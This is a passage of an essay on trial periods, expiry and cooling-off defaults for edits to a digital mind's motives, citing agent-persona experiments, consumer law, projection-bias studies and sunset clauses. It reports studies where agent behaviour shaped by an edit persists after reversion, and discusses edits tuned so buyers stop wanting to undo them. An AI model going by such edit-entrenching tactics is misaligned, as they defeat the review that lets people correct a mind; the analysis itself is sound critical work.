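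In the model, the translator has to wait until the end of the trial even if she notices a fault in the second week. If she can revert as soon as a fault appears, an eight-month trial saves 170 units on average and a two-year trial saves 183. A long trial then does little harm, because she rarely keeps a bad edit for the whole trial. This depends on her noticing the fault and wanting to act. If the edit makes her passive or makes her approve of it, she won't revert early, and she again has to rely on a review at a fixed date by someone the edit hasn't affected.

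### Fast minds and slower friends

The illustration measures everything on one clock, but, as Finney noted of Bailey's daily review, a fast mind gets far more out of a day than the people around it. If the translator runs ten times as fast as the people she deals with, she learns about the edit at her own speed, while their reliance on her grows at theirs. The best length is then about 48 calendar days, which gives her nearly sixteen months of experience, and the expected saving rises from 145 to 190 units.

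That is the most favourable case. Some of what she needs to learn depends on other people. She can't find out how she reacts to a rival winning a prize until somebody awards one, and running faster would only make the wait longer for her. If her friends and clients are also fast minds, their dealings with her accumulate as quickly as her own experience does. It might be better to set the length by events, so that the trial lasts until, say, she has finished two books and had one bad review.

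### What reversion leaves behind

The illustration also assumes that undoing a bad edit really undoes it. Tallam's small experiment, in which 68 per cent of a change in an agent's behaviour survived the reversion, gives a reason to doubt this. Tallam compared four versions of an agent built on a small OpenAI model:

- the control had a self-description that stressed care and uncertainty, and no stored memories;
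- the second had an edited description that stressed quick, decisive answers;
- the third had the edited description and memories that it had stored while dealing with users who rewarded speed and confidence;
- the fourth had the original description back but kept those memories.

Each version faced five tasks with incomplete information: rolling out a security patch, handling a suspicious payment, advising on what to say about a data breach, approving a supplier's contract, and releasing an urgent software fix. A larger model scored the answers.

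| Version | Decisiveness | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with its current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | 7.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited, with memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Reverted, with memories | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The result was worse for thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty, where about 94 per cent of the decline remained. This figure comes from the same calculation as the 68 per cent, which was (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0).

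Five tasks and one family of models can't support a general estimate. The experiment also had no control agent that kept the original description throughout while dealing with the same users, so the effect of their preferences can't be separated from the effect of the edit. The users had told the agent that they liked fast, confident answers, and a careful assistant who knew that might reasonably keep her answers short. So some of the 68 per cent may be ordinary learning, which a trial is supposed to produce, rather than a remnant of the edit.

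In the follow-up, Tallam replaced the agent's memories of its users with fifty unrelated technical questions and answers, which removed that explanation but introduced another. The stored answers were brief, and one model may simply have copied their style. Its replies averaged 575 characters after the reversion, compared with 1,580 in the control.

There is better evidence that memories can carry a character. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) simulated a society of fifty agents, each with a fixed persona and a memory it wrote itself. They then gave some agents either another agent's persona or its memories. Across twenty pairs, either swap moved the recipient's behaviour about 60 per cent of the way towards the donor's, with memories moving it slightly farther. However, these agents received all of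 another agent's memories, whereas the translator would keep only ninety days of her own.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) reports a much more successful reversion. A personal assistant called Paul, which ran on a Claude model, had begun to refer to Paul as somebody else. The software had kept the conversation but stopped supplying Paul's description after the first turn. In tests without the description, a single automated status check made the agent disown the name in eight of ten sessions. In a later test, restoring the description brought Paul back in all ten sessions, with the conversation history still in place.

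The two results are compatible because Fraile Navarro looked mainly at who the agent thought it was, while Tallam looked at how it did its work. A mind might recover its sense of identity at once and still keep the habits it formed under an edit. It might also seem normal without having recovered. Fraile Navarro found that among agents that had gone back to chatting normally after a user corrected them, only one in eighteen still spoke as Paul when asked who was talking, compared with all seventeen controls.

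Errors can similarly outlast a reset. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), researchers pressed language models to accept wrong answers and then applied an ordinary reset. After the reset, Mistral-7B got wrong 80 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly before the pressure. When the researchers moved the wrong answers to different option letters, the models were still drawn to the content of the old answer rather than its old letter.

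If these findings carry over even partly to digital minds, restoring only the edited desire may not be enough. Short of a full rollback, the translator could keep the memories and mark them as formed under the edit, so that she treats the habits and opinions in them with some suspicion. She could also test the reversion early by going back to her old motives for an afternoon on day seven, doing the same tasks as the copy saved on day 0, and comparing the results. A large difference would be a reason to stop the trial while there was still little to undo.

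Tallam expects reversion to work less well the longer it is delayed, because other parts of the system adapt to the edit. The experiment did not vary the delay, so this is a conjecture. If reversion in the single-review illustration leaves behind an extra 5 per cent of a bad edit's effect for every month of the trial, the best length drops from nearly eight months to just under five, and the expected saving from 145 to 102.

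### Satisfaction with a decision that is still open

Even an edit that turns out well stays provisional until the trial ends. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) tested whether people like a choice less when they can still change it. They taught Harvard students to develop photographs, and each student made two prints and gave one up. Some students had a few days to swap prints. The others could not swap, because their rejected prints went to England immediately.

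The researchers analysed later ratings from 25 students, excluding the only one who had asked for a swap. Students whose choice was final came to like their print more, relative to the one they had given up, than students who could swap. This gap was still there about a week after the chance to swap had passed, though the evidence for it was weaker by then. Another thirty students predicted that the chance to swap would make no difference to how they would feel.

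Students who knew that their choice was final might have chosen more carefully, so in a second experiment students chose between two art posters and learned only afterwards whether they could exchange their pick. Fifteen minutes later, the fourteen with a final choice had moved their poster up an average of 0.7 places in a ranking of nine, while the fifteen who could exchange theirs had barely moved it. When the researchers described both versions to 89 other students, 66 per cent said they would prefer the one that allowed exchanges.

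Gilbert and Ebert think people make the best of what they can't change and keep looking for faults in what they can. As support, they mention a suggestion that American marriages became less satisfying as divorce became more acceptable. This adds little, because so many other things changed over the same years.

Later research is mixed. In a 2015 study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset*, the psychologist Rebecca Shiner repeated the poster experiment and divided the students by how they make decisions. Those who settle for a good enough option were happier with a final choice, while those who search for the best option were happier when they could change it. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review, therefore overstates the evidence when it says that earlier research "unequivocally" found less satisfaction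 and more regret after reversible decisions.

In *Virtual Choice Architecture and Online Dating*, D'Angelo (2017) had people pick a potential partner from either six or twenty-four profiles. A week later, being able to change the choice had not affected satisfaction by itself, but people who had chosen from the large set and could change their minds were the least satisfied group. The study had 152 undergraduate participants (Knutson, 2017, *Online dating study shows too many choices can lead to dissatisfaction*), far more than either of the original experiments.

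Li, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction*, did find the effect. They asked 130 graduate students in Shanghai to hire one of three similar candidates for an imaginary company. Satisfaction fell during the session among the 64 students who could still change their decision, although only three did. This group also thought more about how things might have gone with another candidate and expected more regret.

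Some people probably are more satisfied with some decisions when they can't reverse them, but the studies used prints, posters and imaginary employees, which are very different from one's own motives. Gilbert and Ebert accept that the right to change is worth having when the consequences are hard to foresee and a dreadful mistake is fairly likely, which is true of many motivational edits. Greater satisfaction also doesn't show that an edit is good, since a mind that can't undo a bad edit might learn to like it.

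Reverting an edit may itself lead to regret. Science Norway describes a study by the researcher Kirkebøen in which people who changed their minds felt more regret, even when the outcome was good. Kirkebøen suggests this is because they have a specific option they gave up to think about, and have probably compared more alternatives. If the translator reverts the edit, she might miss it even though she was right to revert it.

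Without these drawbacks, a longer trial would be better. Suppose the translator's estimate that seven edits in ten are good is right, and she can leave a bad one as soon as she notices a fault. If each month of uncertainty reduces the value of a good edit by 1 unit, the best trial length is about ten months. At 3 units a month, it is about six and a half months.

### What other people need to rely on

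A trial also leaves other people unsure what the translator will want next year. Very little has been written about this for digital minds, so the argument has to start from ordinary life. A contract can oblige her to deliver a book whatever she wants by then, but not to care about it. The publisher may also be relying on her to care, because no contract covers every choice a translator makes.

Promises are similar. They are supposed to hold even when the promiser's wants change, and she would still remember her promises after reversion. Suppose that during the trial she promised to help a younger translator with his career. After reversion she might keep the promise by turning up every week but resent each success he had, which is not what he was hoping for.

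Trust depends even more on motives. A colleague who tells the translator about his failures is counting on her not to use them to compete for attention. He might trust her as edited but have good reason not to confide in her if she could revert in a month. Fraile Navarro raises the related concern that an undisclosed change in who is speaking could affect what patients tell AI companions. The translator's friends could easily miss her reversion too, so she ought to tell them about the trial, even though some will then hold back until it ends.

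In the society that Alisch and colleagues simulated, agents wrote to many others at first and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Once a pair had been in touch for seven hours in a row, it had about a nine in ten chance of continuing into the next hour. A pair that had fallen silent had little more than a one in a hundred chance of resuming in any given hour. The emotions and traits that two agents expressed in their first two hours of contact helped to predict whether they would become a lasting pair, while similarity in their fixed personalities mostly did not. That last pattern did not appear with a different model, Llama 4 Scout, so it may not be general. If digital minds did make friends this way, an edit that changed how the translator came across would change whom she became close to. Those friendships could be well established before the trial ended, and old friends she had neglected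 might not come back.

The default affects how much other people can rely on the translator. In the earlier illustration of a hundred minds, 48 edits stayed in force under the expiry default and 80 under the persistence default. A publisher who knew only these figures would take a much bigger risk by planning around an edit that would lapse by default. James Madison similarly worried that laws with a fixed end would discourage steady work. The translator can reduce the publisher's risk by reviewing the edit early and announcing her decision. But other people's need for certainty is not a reason to keep a bad edit, and they already live with ordinary people changing.

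### Whether a trial resembles the permanent state

The trial is meant to show the translator what life with the edit would be like, but for those ninety days she knows that the edit may be reversed. Gilbert and Ebert give the example of buying a small sports car. A committed owner comes to enjoy how snug it is, while a buyer with the right to return it keeps noticing how cramped it is and may go on noticing after deciding to keep it.

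Other research suggests how an open decision might have this effect. *Keeping one's options open* (2011) reports that ideas connected with a decision stay more active in people's minds while they can still change it. *How decision reversibility affects motivation* (2014) proposes that reversible decisions strengthen the motivation to prevent bad outcomes more than the motivation to pursue good ones. This would complicate a trial of a motive, because knowing that the edit was reversible would itself change the translator's motivation. If she seemed anxious and joyless on day sixty, the cause could be either the edit or the trial.

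She would also behave differently during a trial than under a permanent edit. A weaker desire for recognition might be most valuable on a project that takes five years and brings no credit, such as compiling a dictionary. She would be unwise to start one if she expected to crave recognition again in the spring. The trial would then leave out the work for which the edit suited her best, and she would undervalue the edit.

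A trial can also make an edit seem better than it would be if permanent. A digital mind who gives up her ambition for a trial might cheerfully turn down a prize nomination because she knows she can have her ambition back, and feel the loss only once the edit is permanent. Her friends might put up with her new indifference for ninety days but tire of it in the second year. Nobody has measured whether such errors would be larger than those that make an edit seem worse.

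She could make the trial more realistic by giving up the right to revert for the first sixty days, but she would then have to keep a bad edit for at least that long. She could have someone else choose the review date and keep it from her, though she would still know a review was coming. Making each term longer than the last would gradually bring her closer to the permanent state.

The default might also affect how settled the translator feels, but the experiments on satisfaction provide little evidence about that. In all the experiments that compared changeable choices with final ones, a changeable choice stood unless the person asked to change it, as an edit does under the persistence default. Under the expiry default, the translator's edited motives would disappear unless she acted, and she might find it even harder to settle into them. Researchers could test this on people by repeating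 the poster experiment with a third group, who would lose their chosen poster after a month unless they asked to keep it.

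## Cooling-off periods in consumer law

A cooling-off period is a short time after a purchase in which the buyer can withdraw without giving a reason. If she does nothing, the sale stands, so a cooling-off period is a persistence default with an easy early exit. If the translator had bought her edit from a company that offered a fourteen-day cooling-off period, the edit would stay unless she withdrew. After the fourteenth day, she could withdraw only on the company's terms.

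A buyer who withdraws normally sends the goods back and gets a refund. The buyer of an edit would also need the edit reversed, since a refund alone would leave her with the new motives. Nobody wrote consumer law with such edits in mind, so applying it to them is a thought experiment.

### Why buyers get a second chance

One reason for cooling-off periods is sales pressure. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted its Cooling-Off Rule in 1972 for sales away from a seller's usual premises. An official quoted by the FTC described buyers there as "especially vulnerable to high pressure sales techniques". The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), the main EU law on consumer contracts, cites surprise and psychological pressure. It makes an exception for a trader who visits a home only to take measurements and agrees the sale later, because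 the customer has had time to think about the estimate.

This reason applies when an agent visits the translator an hour after her rival wins a prize. A digital mind could be more exposed than a homeowner, because a seller who obtained a copy of it could first try a thousand pitches on the copy.

A second reason for cooling-off periods is that people sometimes buy in a passing emotional state. The translator is most likely to pay for relief from envy on the day her envy is worst.

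The third reason for a cooling-off period is that buyers can judge some goods only by using them. EU lawmakers gave people who buy at a distance a right to withdraw because these buyers can't see the goods first. This reason fits edits to a digital mind's motivations best, since the mind can't inspect a new motive without installing it.

An edit should have a waiting period before installation to guard against decisions made under pressure or in a passing mood. It should also have a trial period afterwards, so that its effects can be learned through use. The EU rule for goods covers both stages. A buyer can withdraw before delivery, and the fourteen-day withdrawal period starts only when the goods arrive.

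Fourteen days is a short time in which to learn about a motive, though. In the earlier illustration of trial lengths, where 59 per cent of bad edits became apparent within three months, only about 13 per cent would do so within fourteen days, and 3 per cent within three days.

### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | What the buyer can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Cooling-Off Rule | Cancel certain face-to-face sales within three business days | In force |
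| US "click to cancel" rule | Leave a subscription easily | Struck down in July 2025 |
| EU right of withdrawal | Withdraw from distance and off-premises contracts within 14 days | In force, with an online withdrawal function since June 2026 |
| UK right at sign-up | Cancel within 14 days | In force, with new subscription rules due in January 2027 |
| UK right at renewal | Cancel within 14 days after a trial or long contract renews | Draft, due in January 2027 |

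The American right covers only sales at the buyer's home, workplace or dormitory, or at a seller's temporary location, such as a hotel room or a fairground. SLLS's *What is the “three day rule”?*, a legal guide, gives thresholds of $25 for sales at home and $130 at temporary locations. The seller must tell the buyer about the right and provide two copies of a cancellation form, according to an FTC leaflet reproduced in Elmwood Park's *Buyer’s Remorse* (2019). Fox Rothschild, a law firm, lists online and telephone sales among the exemptions. A digital mind would presumably buy its edits online, so this rule would rarely help it.

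American law on subscriptions is unsettled. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines the practice as treating a customer's silence as acceptance, which makes it a persistence default under which the customer keeps being charged. The FTC's 2024 "click to cancel" rule would have made these subscriptions easier to cancel, but the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025. Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* explains that the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires.

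In February 2026 the FTC formally restored the older rule. That rule dates from 1973 and covers only prenotification plans, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* notes. In such a plan, familiar from book clubs, the seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer refuses.

On 11 March the FTC asked the public whether to amend the rule, with comments due by 13 April (Gibson Dunn, *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur*, 2026). No federal replacement appears to have followed. The FTC still enforces an older statute on online subscriptions, and some local governments have adopted their own rules. Since 1 October, a New York City rule has required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, 2026).

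The EU right is much broader. It covers most purchases made online, by telephone or away from a trader's premises, and the buyer needs no reason to withdraw. Member states can extend the period to thirty days for sales that follow an uninvited home visit. If a trader doesn't tell customers about the right, the customers have up to twelve more months to use it.

Online sellers have also had to provide a withdrawal function since 19 June 2026, according to K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026). Better Regulation's *Article 11a Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (2023) requires a prominent control, labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, that stays available for the whole withdrawal period. The customer identifies the contract and then confirms the withdrawal. The Council of the EU (2023) argued that withdrawing from a contract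 should be no more burdensome than entering it.

The British reform is the most relevant to trials. The UK government's *Government response to consultation on the implementation of the new subscription contracts* (2026) sets out two fourteen-day cooling-off periods, one at sign-up and another after a trial or a contract of a year or more renews automatically. Sellers will also have to send reminders and let people who signed up online cancel online. *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date, but according to Subscription Compass's *UK subscription rules January 2027*, the regulations were still in draft on 5 December 2026.

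The second period deals with a weakness in the first. If a free trial lasts a month, the fourteen days after sign-up end before the customer has paid anything, when she has little to regret. The renewal period begins when she starts paying, and the charge itself may get her attention. If the translator's trial became permanent on day ninety, she would have no such prompt, because she would feel the same before and after. A seller could create a prompt by delaying payment until day ninety.

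The UK government also considered an option closer to expiry, under which sellers of digital content would have needed the customer's active consent at the end of the trial to keep supplying it. A customer who consented would have given up the second cooling-off period. Officials saw a risk that supply would have to pause, and most businesses thought the scheme unworkable. The government instead chose automatic renewal with the second cooling-off period. A pause in an edit would do more harm than a pause in access to films, because once the translator's old motives returned, she might not ask for the edit back.

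### What the exceptions would do to an edit

The EU right of withdrawal might not cover an edit, even if the law treated a digital mind as a consumer. The directive gives no right of withdrawal for goods made to a customer's specifications, such as tailor-made curtains, and an edit fitted to one mind's desires seems similar. The directive also excludes healthcare, so it might not apply at all to a clinic that sold the same edit as a treatment.

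Digital content has a different exception. A customer can agree to immediate supply and acknowledge that she loses the right to withdraw by doing so. If this rule applied to edits, the translator could give up her protection by asking the company to install the edit that afternoon.

The exceptions have reasonable purposes. A trader can't resell curtains cut for somebody else's windows, and British businesses told the government they feared customers would "binge and cancel", watching a great deal in a few days and then claiming a refund. A seller of edits could have the same complaint if a nervous mind bought courage for one public speech and returned it the next morning. The government was not persuaded that bingeing was a substantial risk after a trial renews, and it settled on proportionate refunds, so that customers pay for the service they have received. Proportionate refunds would also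 work for an edit that a mind returns after using it.

For physical goods, EU law distinguishes between inspecting something and using it. A buyer may try on a garment but not wear it. If she does wear it, she can still withdraw from the purchase but must pay for any resulting loss in value. This distinction doesn't apply to an edit, because the only way to test a motive is to have it, so charging the translator for use would mean charging her for finding out what she had bought.

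### Coats bought on cold days

The best evidence on passing states concerns what economists call projection bias. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, describe it as exaggerating how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. Lecture slides by Bushong (2025), in *Behavioral Economics*, give a simple version of their model:

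ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

Here u(c, s) is the true value of having c in a future state s, and ũ is what a person now in state s′ expects that value to be. The number α measures the bias, from 0, where her forecast is accurate, to 1, where she assumes she will always feel as she does now.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that relief from craving recognition is worth 1 unit to the translator on an ordinary day and 5 units on the day a rival wins a prize. If α is 0.4, then on the day of the prize she expects relief to be worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 units on an ordinary day. She would therefore buy an edit priced at 2 units a day, even though it is worth only 1 unit on most days.

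Bushong points out that repeated chances to buy make this error worse. A person who should not buy has to resist every time, because giving in once is enough to complete the purchase. If an edit is always on sale, she will eventually face the choice on a bad day.

An experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Bushong summarises, shows the bias. They asked 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam to choose a healthy or an unhealthy snack for delivery a week later. Among those who would probably be full when the snack arrived, 42 per cent of those who were hungry when choosing picked the unhealthy snack, compared with 26 per cent of those who were full.

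Returns can be used to look for the same mistake in real purchases. If cold weather leads people to overestimate how much they will want a warm coat, those who order on cold days should send more coats back. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, tested this with catalogue orders for cold-weather items. They estimated that if the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower, the probability of a return rose by 3.95 per cent. If this is a proportional increase, 1,000 returns would become about 1,040 for the same number of orders.

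The effect is small, but return figures include only the mistakes that people noticed and took the trouble to undo. They leave out, for example, buyers who regretted a coat but never returned it.

Weather also affects much larger purchases. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* used more than forty million vehicle transactions and found that purchases of convertibles and four-wheel drives depended heavily on the weather that day. Bonan et al. (2024) found that customers of an Italian online retailer bought more air conditioners on hotter days. A high price doesn't seem to prevent the error, so a digital mind might make it too, even if it takes care over an expensive edit.

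A cooling-off period corrects errors caused by a temporary state only if it outlasts that state. Three business days may be too short for a cold spell to pass, and envy of a colleague who won a prize may last even longer while the publicity continues.

Edits add a further difficulty because they change the state of the mind that has to judge them. The coat buyer's tastes stay the same when the weather turns mild, so she can judge the coat by the standard she used when she ordered it. The translator feels calm a week after her edit because it is working, and she has to predict from that calm state what life would be like without it.

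Projection bias could mislead her in either direction. She might underestimate how strongly the craving would return and give up an edit she needs, as a patient might stop taking a medicine because she feels well. She might also underestimate how much she would enjoy praise again and keep an edit that deprives her of that pleasure.

### Growing attached to what one tries

A return right may encourage people to take something home, believing they can easily give it up. Evidence suggests they underestimate how attached they will become. Bushong describes an experiment by Loewenstein and Adler with 27 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University and 39 business students in Pittsburgh. The researchers showed everyone a mug and said they would each receive one that they could sell. Half predicted the lowest price they would accept. After a delay, everyone received a mug and named an actual price.

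| Group | Predicted price | Actual price | Actual price among those who made no prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | $3.73 | $5.40 | $6.46 |
| Pittsburgh | $3.27 | $4.56 | $4.98 |

Once they owned the mug, the students asked about 40 per cent more for it than they had predicted. Students who had made no prediction asked for even more, so predicting does not seem to have inflated the later prices. Economists call the extra value people place on what they own the endowment effect, and Loewenstein and colleagues argue that projection bias magnifies it.

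A seller of edits could profit from this. On day 0, the translator would see almost no risk in a free trial because she would expect to give the edit up as easily as she took it. By day 90, she might ask much more to give it up than she had ever thought it was worth.

The experiment measured attachment to a mug, in small groups, and did not vary the length of a return period, so it can't show that a long return period creates more attachment than a short one. The photograph and poster experiments suggest an opposing effect, since students liked their choice less when they could still change it. Both effects could occur in one trial, with possession making the translator fonder of the edit and the option to reverse it making her less fond. No one knows which effect would be stronger for a motive.

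People also misjudge how attached others are. In another experiment on Bushong's slides, Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein gave mugs to 19 of 43 Cornell students. On average, owners wanted $6.37 to sell their mugs, and the other students would pay $1.85 for one. But the non-owners guessed that owners would want only $4.39, and the owners guessed that non-owners would pay $3.93. If the translator on day 90 and her saved copy from day 0 made the same mistake, each would be surprised at how much they disagreed and might suspect the other of being unreasonable.

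### How often buyers withdraw

Buyers seem to rarely use cooling-off rights. For a 2014 article, *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses that have to offer these rights, and the businesses reported that few customers cancelled. Sovern calls the protection "illusory" in the article's subtitle.

Low use of cooling-off periods could mean that customers are happy or that they are inattentive. The card subscribers discussed earlier had, on average, an 18 per cent chance of reconsidering a subscription each month. At that rate, only about 9 per cent would reconsider within fourteen days and 2 per cent within three. If 200 of 1,000 buyers regretted a purchase, about 18 would withdraw if they had fourteen days and 4 if they had three. The true figures should be higher, because buyers probably think more about a new purchase than an old subscription,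 but a regulator who saw so few withdrawals could easily conclude that nearly everyone was satisfied.

British figures suggest that many people keep subscriptions they don't want even when they already have a right to cancel. The UK government estimates that people hold 9.7 million unwanted subscriptions, including 3.6 million that rolled over from free or discounted trials. Together these cost £1.6 billion a year. The government expects its combined measures (information, reminders, easier exits and the second cooling-off period) to benefit consumers by £400 million a year. Even if all of that came from ending unwanted subscriptions, three-quarters of the spending on them would remain.

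### Sellers who talk buyers out of protection

An expiry default could help buyers who never withdraw, because the edit would lapse without any complaint from them, but a company that earns more when edits continue will try to get buyers to reaffirm them. *When Nudges Fail*, a 2013 article by the law professor Lauren Willis, examined a similar contest over bank overdrafts. From 2010, American banks could not charge fees for covering overdrafts on cash withdrawals and one-off card payments unless the customer had agreed to the service.

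Banks tried to get customers to agree. Willis argued that firms can undermine every mechanism that makes a default last, and that the people who give up a protective default may be those who would benefit most from it. Automatic enrolment in pensions had worked better because employers had no comparable reason to oppose it. According to Willis, a default is unlikely to hold if a motivated firm opposes it and has access to the customer, and if the customer finds the decision confusing and is unsure what she wants.

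An edit sold for profit could meet all of these conditions. The company wants the renewal and may be in touch with the translator throughout the trial. The choice is hard to understand, and she ordered a trial because she is unsure what she wants. Instead of waiting for day ninety, the company could have her reaffirm the edit in advance by ticking a box at the checkout. Sellers of digital content already ask customers to give up their cooling-off period in a similar way before a film starts, and British businesses told the government that this waiver was critically important to them.

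Willis concluded that such defaults need substantive regulation to support them. For edits, a rule could void any reaffirmation made before the trial ends and forbid the company to offer discounts for reaffirming. This would deal with outside pressure, but a seller of edits, unlike a bank, can also change its customers' motivations directly.

Suppose a company sells 100 edits, of which 30 are bad, and 80 per cent of dissatisfied buyers withdraw. It pays 24 refunds. It then adds a little contentment to the edit, so that 27 of the 30 buyers who would have been dissatisfied no longer mind. The company now pays only 2 or 3 refunds, though the edits are otherwise as bad as before. A prominent withdrawal button would make no difference to those 27 buyers, because it only makes withdrawing easier and they no longer want to withdraw.

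This could happen without the company planning it. If it tested many versions of the edit and kept whichever produced the fewest refunds, it would tend to select versions that made buyers content to keep them, whether or not the buyers were better off. Its engineers could sincerely believe they were improving the product. Refund rates and customer ratings help to expose a bad coat, but the worst edits would then have the fewest refunds and the highest ratings.

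Some added contentment would be a legitimate effect of the edit. The translator wants to be calmer, and calmer people complain less, so a low refund rate may mean that the edit did what she paid for. To test whether the edit also discourages refunds by changing her attitude to it, an outsider could compare it with a version that reduces the same desire but leaves that attitude alone. If buyers of that version withdrew far more often and could give good reasons, the seller would need to explain the difference.

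Consumer law mostly relies on the buyer to inspect the goods. Medicine relies much less on the patient's inspection, because patients often can't judge a treatment by how they feel about it. In many countries, a regulator examines a drug before anyone can sell it. An edit that changes its buyer's judgement needs the same kind of examination before sale, by people who have not installed it and earn nothing from its renewal.

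## Sunset clauses in legislation

Legislatures have used both expiry and persistence defaults for centuries. A law with a sunset clause lapses on a set date unless the legislature re-enacts it, while a law without one stays in force until the legislature repeals it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, notes that the two kinds of law differ formally only in this default. The difference still has large effects because passing any bill takes so much effort.

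Some temporary laws were openly experimental. In 1705 the English Parliament passed a three-year law that for the first time allowed honest bankrupts to clear their debts, and it later extended the law several times. The first American bankruptcy law, passed in 1800, had a five-year term, but it was so unpopular that Congress repealed it after three. These laws resemble a trial of a motivational edit, except that a new bankruptcy law doesn't alter the minds of the legislators who will judge it.

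### Jefferson and Madison

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind the next. He held that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it and take what it produces but may not leave it burdened with their debts. From French mortality tables he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in eighteen years and eight months, which he rounded up to nineteen years. By then the majority that had made a law would be gone, so he concluded that every law expires after nineteen years and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

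Jefferson anticipated the objection that a generation able to repeal a law is as free as one whose laws expire. He answered that the power of repeal "is not an equivalent", and would be one only if the majority could always get its way without impediment. In practice, he argued, a law already in force is hard to change because the people can't assemble, their representation is unequal, and every proposal has to pass various checks. Factions also capture public councils, bribery corrupts them, and representatives follow their own interests.

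In his February 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison argued that a constitution that needed renewing might lapse before anyone had agreed on its replacement, leaving a period with no government. Regular revision would also create factions and weaken the respect that a constitution gains with age. He thought a generation could borrow to repel an invasion or to build things its successors would use, and that the successors should then pay their share of the debt.

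Madison's objections to expiry dates for ordinary laws were practical. Most property rights depend on legislation, so each expiry would set off a violent struggle between people who wanted the old rules back and people who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as the date approached, and uncertainty would discourage steady work. He also argued that the obstacles Jefferson saw to repealing bad laws would make it just as hard to renew good ones.

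Madison preferred to infer consent to a law when nobody openly dissents. Without such tacit assent, he argued, everyone who came of age would have to expressly agree to every existing law, and even to majority rule.

He still granted in his letter that sunset clauses are useful in some cases, and according to Gersen, he had successfully proposed one for an early federal customs law in 1789. Elbridge Gerry, another member of that Congress, pointed out that without an end date, the president or a single chamber could block a repeal.

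An example shows how Jefferson and Madison could both be right. Suppose a bill needs the support of the House, the Senate and the president, and each independently supports a sensible bill 80 per cent of the time. A sensible repeal or renewal then succeeds about 51 per cent of the time. So about half of bad laws survive an attempt to repeal them when laws have no expiry date, and about half of good laws lapse when laws have sunset clauses.

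The same arithmetic applies to an edit with two reviewers. If the translator and her saved copy must both agree to depart from the default, and each independently supports the right action 80 per cent of the time, they will take it only 64 per cent of the time. Requiring both to agree may catch mistakes, but it also makes the default more likely to stand.

### The exchange applied to one mind

Jefferson's premise that the dead may not rule the living mostly fails for a single mind. The translator who ordered the edit is still alive on day ninety, and people can bind their later selves by making promises. A very deep edit might change her so much that her earlier self resembled a previous generation, but even then the premise wouldn't favour expiry, because a lapsed edit brings back even older motives, whereas a lapsed law leaves the living free of it. She has no blank state to return to,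 so if she does nothing, a decision by some earlier version of her prevails whether the default is to keep the edit or let it expire.

His point about obstacles is stronger. A mind has no factions in the ordinary sense, but it may be inattentive, and its motives may compete. The translator might keep putting off reversion because her wish for comfort is strongest whenever she thinks about the procedure, even though most of what she cares about favours going back. A seller who offers her a discount for keeping the edit comes close to bribing her. A right to revert is therefore less useful to a mind like hers than it seems, though it is nearly as good as an expiry date for a designed mind that never forgets a date and can revert in a second.

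A single edit has no counterpart to Madison's interregnum, because the translator always has some motives. She could face something similar only if reversion took weeks or someone had damaged the record of her old motives.

Disputes over renewing an edit would be milder than those in a legislature, since nobody stands to lose an estate. But if a digital mind's wish for calm conflicts with her wish for success, each review reopens a question she had stopped thinking about, and weekly reviews might keep her from ever settling it.

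The objection about steady work still applies almost in full, as the five-year dictionary example showed. Madison also said that uncertainty favours shrewd people over everyone else. For example, a publisher who knew the translator's review date could wait until her craving had returned and then offer her a prize nomination instead of money.

The argument for relying on tacit assent is much weaker for one mind than for a nation. Madison needed tacit assent because new citizens keep arriving and nobody can ask them all about every law. A single mind has no new members and can easily ask itself. Silence is also poor evidence of consent when the edit may have caused it. The translator's silence on day ninety would count as consent only if she knew the date, could revert the edit, and would have spoken up about a bad one. A clan of a thousand copies that shared one edit and kept making new copies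 would have the same problem as Madison's nation.

### Whether an expiry date improves review

Gersen argues that temporary laws suit uncertain problems because legislators know more by the second vote. They also help after a shock, when frightened people tend to overestimate the danger and demand action, because they let Congress respond without committing itself for long. About half of the powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, were due to expire in 2005. Congress extended them for a few months, then renewed most in March 2006. An expiry date could likewise lead the translator to reconsider, in a calmer mood, an edit she had bought out of envy.

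Repeated votes may also make lobbyists more honest, because legislators can punish them at the next renewal for misleading claims. A company that needed the translator to approve its edit again would have a similar reason to describe it accurately, unless the edit itself made her approve it.

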